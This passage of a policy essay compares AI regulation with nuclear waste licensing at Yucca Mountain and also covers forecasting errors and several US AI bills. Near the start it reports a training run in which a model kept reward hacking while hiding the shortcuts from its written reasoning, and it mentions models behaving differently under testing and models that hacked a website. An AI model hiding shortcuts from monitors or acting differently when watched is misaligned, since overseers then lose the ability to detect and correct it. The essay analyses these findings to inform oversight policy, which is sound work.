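Weighing a piece of Alloy 22 does not change how it corrodes. But developers use measurements of an AI model's behaviour to train it, and this training can change the measurements without changing the behaviour they were meant to track.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training against such shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning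 them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent (figures quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there were 1,260 at the end of training for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have increased about fourfold, from 112 to about 459. A developer who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause. The run was small, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-size model.

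This is good evidence for Feakins and colleagues' view that a safety case should cover how developers built the system. The training record shows why it isn't reassuring that the finished model's reasoning rarely mentions shortcuts, but somebody who received only the model might reasonably be reassured. Models may also behave differently when they can tell someone is testing them, a possibility Google's report considers too.

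### Forecasts with quick answers

Developers and regulators also rely on experts to judge what future models will be able to do. Nobody will ever find out which of DOE's ten volcanologists gave the best estimate, but forecasts about AI can often be checked within months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what had happened. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

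The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had also expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

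Some people overestimated how fast AI would progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described exceptionally fast progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had co-written the scenario, checked its measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as described. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75 percent.

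Finding out quickly whether a forecast was right has two advantages that DOE's experts lacked. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025, when he realised that he had given too little weight to the faster trend since 2024. Others can also give more weight to forecasters with better records, as Roger Cooke's method does. The results also confirm that agreement between experts can mislead. Superforecasters, researchers and the public mostly made the same mistake, so asking more people from these groups would not have corrected it.

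A good forecasting record is still narrow evidence. Todd reports five formal forecasts of his own. Three fell within the range he had given, and two were much too low. Five forecasts are too few to measure his accuracy well, particularly since one cause, the faster trend, could explain both misses. Nearly all the forecasts he scored concern how capable AI will be or how much money it will earn. Predicting every FrontierMath score correctly would not show any skill at judging whether a model will do something dangerous once in a million uses or once in a billion.

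## What a law on AI could and could not take from Yucca Mountain

Testing alone cannot show that an AI model will cause a disaster less than once in a billion uses. A legislature that wants to regulate such models must therefore decide who has to prove what, and how much doubt to accept. Congress made those decisions for nuclear waste in 1982 and 1992, and by early December 2026 it had three serious proposals for making them for AI. This is only an analogy, since rock and software have little in common, but in both cases officials must decide whether to allow something without conclusive evidence of how it will behave.

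### The bills

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None of the three has become law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Celeste Maloy, the Republican, as saying that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use.

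Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would require a licence for each advanced model before its release.

The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three, went to House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan revised it in November, adding a category of catastrophic risk for AI that trains its own more powerful successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind, but the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. Other details may also have changed.

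A fourth text was a draft bill that the developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made dangerous releases even harder to prevent. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) described the bill's test for blocking a model and its rules for evaluators.

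| Law or proposal | Who does the checking | How the government could stop the project or model |
|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | NRC's staff, then a hearing | Refuse a licence because DOE has not proved its case |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse to approve release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Independent organisations with a federal licence | Find an imminent catastrophic risk |
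| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model would help somebody cause a disaster. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, that risk is surely enough to refuse approval. If the government has to show that the model is dangerous, it will probably lose, because 30 percent is well short of even "more likely than not".

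The burden of proof was on DOE at Yucca Mountain and on SKB in Sweden, so the Swedish court could advise against the copper canisters without finding that they would fail. Under Anthropic's draft, a model would stay on the market if the evidence were as mixed as it was in Sweden. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is similar. A developer can demand a quick hearing on an emergency order, and the Commerce Secretary must justify the order there, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

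There is a reasonable case for making the government prove that an AI system is dangerous. An order to stop a product can cost its maker billions, and officials can be wrong or act from political motives. A court is a sensible protection against that. But a developer knows far more about its model than the government does, and putting the burden of proof on the government rewards a developer for not looking closely for dangers.

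Requiring an *imminent* risk narrows the power further. Under the ordinary meaning of the word, regulators could not have refused Yucca Mountain, since a package that fails in year 200,000 threatens nobody soon. The July text may be broader, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A developer's lawyers would argue for the narrower reading, so Congress should settle the point in the statute.

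### Who does the checking

DOE could not choose its reviewer, and NRC had its own permanent staff and its own model of the repository. AI has no comparable reviewer yet. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, argues that the government must do the checking at first because there is no independent private market for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal rules, adds that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

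The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organisations instead. Andrew Freedman, who runs the group Fathom, supports this because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is meant to create that accountability. An evaluator loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This should work for faults that appear often, but it is much weaker for rare disasters. If each of a careless evaluator's approvals has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the evaluator still has an 82 percent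 chance of a clean record after 20 approvals (0.99²⁰). Developers also choose which evaluator to hire, and they may prefer one that asks for less.

### How much doubt is acceptable

NRC's lawyers treated "reasonable expectation" as the same in substance as the reactor standard, so lawmakers should not spend long on such phrases. The dose limit mattered far more, because anyone could check DOE's projection against it.

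The July text gives numbers only for the size of a catastrophe, which it sets at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It sets no figure for how probable such an event must be. An evaluator must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The benefits equal the expected loss when the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent. If one expert puts that chance at 0.1 percent and another at 2 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion a year by the first estimate and $200 billion by the second, so they disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Their estimates differ by a factor of 20, about as much as those of the most and least worried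 volcanologists on DOE's panel. But the volcanologists' disagreement hardly affected whether the repository would comply, because the projected dose was so far below the limit.

Weighing risks against benefits also changes what counts as a safe product. DOE could not meet the dose limit by pointing out how useful nuclear power is. Under the July text, a model that is profitable or popular enough could be allowed a greater risk, and the people exposed to that risk may not be the ones who benefit.

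Congress could avoid this by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe, as EPA in effect did for cancer. EPA could do that because it had a formula for converting radiation dose into cancer risk. No accepted formula converts a model's test results into a chance of disaster, so a numerical limit for AI would look stricter than it was. The SAFE AI Act leaves the standards for the government to write, and most of its measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait. Judging by Yucca Mountain, 18 months is also optimistic, since EPA took 16 years after the 1992 Act to set the limits now in force.

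### The scientific adviser

The 1992 Act bound EPA to the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which is why Nevada won its case against the 10,000-year limit. The July text contains no requirement as strong. Its expert panels would advise the regulator on granting and revoking evaluators' licences, and developers would have to take account of widely accepted methods, including the industry's own.

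Requiring an agency to follow a scientific adviser's findings stops it from choosing a convenient standard, but also ties the law to the science of one moment. The Academy's committee reported in 1995, and EPA was still bound by its report in 2008. That did little harm in geology. An AI law tied to a 13-year-old report today would rely on advice that predates the basic design of current language models.

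Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it rejected a panel's advice. This would be a weaker protection than the 1992 Act gave, but yearly reports from a panel, each with a public response, would suit AI better than a single binding report.

### Assumptions in the statute

EPA prescribed one diet, one place to live and one careless driller so that DOE and Nevada would not keep arguing over these assumptions. An AI law could similarly prescribe a standard attacker with a fixed budget, a specified skill level and 500 hours to make the model misbehave. Every model would then face the same test, and the public could compare the results.

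Real attackers would not keep to the limits of the assumed attacker. Developers might also train their models to resist that attacker in particular, whereas DOE could not adapt the mountain in this way. The assumption would be useful only if the regulator kept updating it, and real attacks would at least show what to change.

The July text already contains one fixed assumption that could become outdated. It covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The regulator must consider improvements in efficiency, but it may only raise this threshold, not lower it. If a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations today and training becomes four times as efficient, a developer could build an equally dangerous one with 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold, and the law would not apply to it. NRC's fixed percolation rate for the mountain might also have been wrong, but technical progress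 would not have made it less accurate.

### Renewal

Evidence about a model becomes outdated faster than evidence about rock, so approval should expire sooner than the five years EPA allows at WIPP. The July text handles this well by requiring a yearly audit of large developers and a yearly review of the rules for their safety plans. Under it, an evaluator can also lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. At Yucca Mountain, anyone who thought a rule was out of date had to petition NRC to change it.

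Under the July text, a provisional emergency order ends after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The government therefore has to justify keeping a prohibition in place, whereas at WIPP the operator, DOE, has to justify continuing to operate.

A developer must also publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how it deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which let others run their own copies). But a model can become more dangerous without any such change, such as when customers connect it to a power station's controls or somebody publishes a new way to get round its safeguards. An evaluator would assess the largest developers continuously and might notice the new danger, while smaller developers would depend more on their own reports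 and the yearly audit.

### Taking a model back

Nearly all the assurance for Yucca Mountain had to come before closure, because DOE could not watch a sealed repository and repair it in year 50,000. An AI developer can monitor its product in use and switch it off, and several proposals rely on this. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A report commissioned by California's governor in November also called for emergency shutdown orders.

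How much withdrawing a model helps depends on how quickly the developer does it. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10 million uses and people use it a billion times a day, which means 100 failures a day. If the developer notices the problem and withdraws the model after five days, there will have been 500 failures, and after 100 days, 10,000. Quick withdrawal may be enough for minor errors, but if a single failure could cause a disaster, even withdrawal on the first day is too late.

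Developers can also be slow to notice an incident or to tell anyone about it. In May 2026, OpenAI's models hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. The public learned of it in September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A law that relies on withdrawal therefore needs to require developers to report incidents, with penalties large enough to deter them from hiding any. The July text includes such a requirement and fines of up to $1 million a day.

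Some steps can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no order will retrieve every copy. Publishing weights is the closest AI comes to sealing a repository. An AI law could borrow NRC's separate approval for closure almost unchanged. The developer would face a light test before a small trial that it can end at any time, and a much harder one before it releases the weights.

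### Requiring what nobody can yet demonstrate

Many people would like the law to go further and require that a model be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers and users intend even when nobody is watching. None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, requires proof of this. A developer could not provide such proof at present. A study on the use of AI in the nuclear industry, published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, found that methods to validate and understand such systems were still under development.

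Supporters of a demand for proof expect it to force research, and at Yucca Mountain it did. DOE would hardly have calculated doses for a million years, or studied a nickel alloy so closely, if it had not needed a licence. *Safety assessment for deep geological disposal of high-level radioactive waste* (Swift, 2016) describes studying and modelling a site as an iterative process. But DOE concentrated its research on passing the test, and Ewing complained that its work on the chemistry of the spent fuel was limited as a result. If an AI law defined alignment by a particular set of tests, developers would presumably study how to pass them.

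They also say that the developer, who profits from the product, should bear the burden of proof. But DOE bore that burden at Yucca Mountain and so produced most of the evidence, including the faulty corrosion tests that Sandia repeated only after the licence application. Putting the burden on a developer works better if the law also provides money for somebody else to repeat the important experiments.

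The detail in DOE's application gave Nevada specific points to challenge, and Sandia could rerun the archived model. The application's length does seem to support opponents of an AI law who predict that it would create paperwork, but documents of this kind are worth having, unlike a short statement that a company follows best practice.

False confidence is a real danger, and the opponents have the stronger argument about it. Reviewers quoted by Steins (2002), in *Nuclear Waste*, had warned that assessing the mountain "may be beyond the analytical capabilities of any scientific and engineering team". In 2014, NRC's staff found that DOE had succeeded. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic, but the staff had also answered an easier question, because the rules already fixed the assumptions about future population, drilling and much of the climate. People who saw only the word "compliance"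 could easily miss those assumptions.

The remaining fear is that a strict requirement would amount to an undeclared ban. After the 2004 ruling, Bjerstedt (2004) wondered in *Yucca Mountain Nuclear Waste Containment Standard a Hot Topic* whether the United States could license a repository there or anywhere else. But the million-year requirement did not stop the project. NRC's staff thought DOE had met it, and Steve Self, who worked on NRC's review, attributes the standstill to a lack of funds. The WIPP and Onkalo repositories passed demanding reviews of their own. A strict requirement can still cause years of delay, and an AI model might be obsolete by the time it passed. But if a requirement is impossible to meet, regulators are more likely to reinterpret it until somebody can meet it than to let it act as a ban.

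Congress could start with research, as a 2025 Senate bill described by Congress.wiki would. The bill would set up a testing programme, then use the results to recommend standards, certification and licensing rules. This approach avoids demanding a proof that nobody knows how to give. But it is open to Ewing's objection to the Yucca Mountain standard, that people will suspect a regulator of fitting the rules to a product it has already studied.

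The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem another way, by letting the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. Inspectors can count chips and computing hours without knowing whether a model is aligned. Computing hours may predict danger as poorly as groundwater travel time predicted dose, but limiting them could at least allow time to find a better measure.
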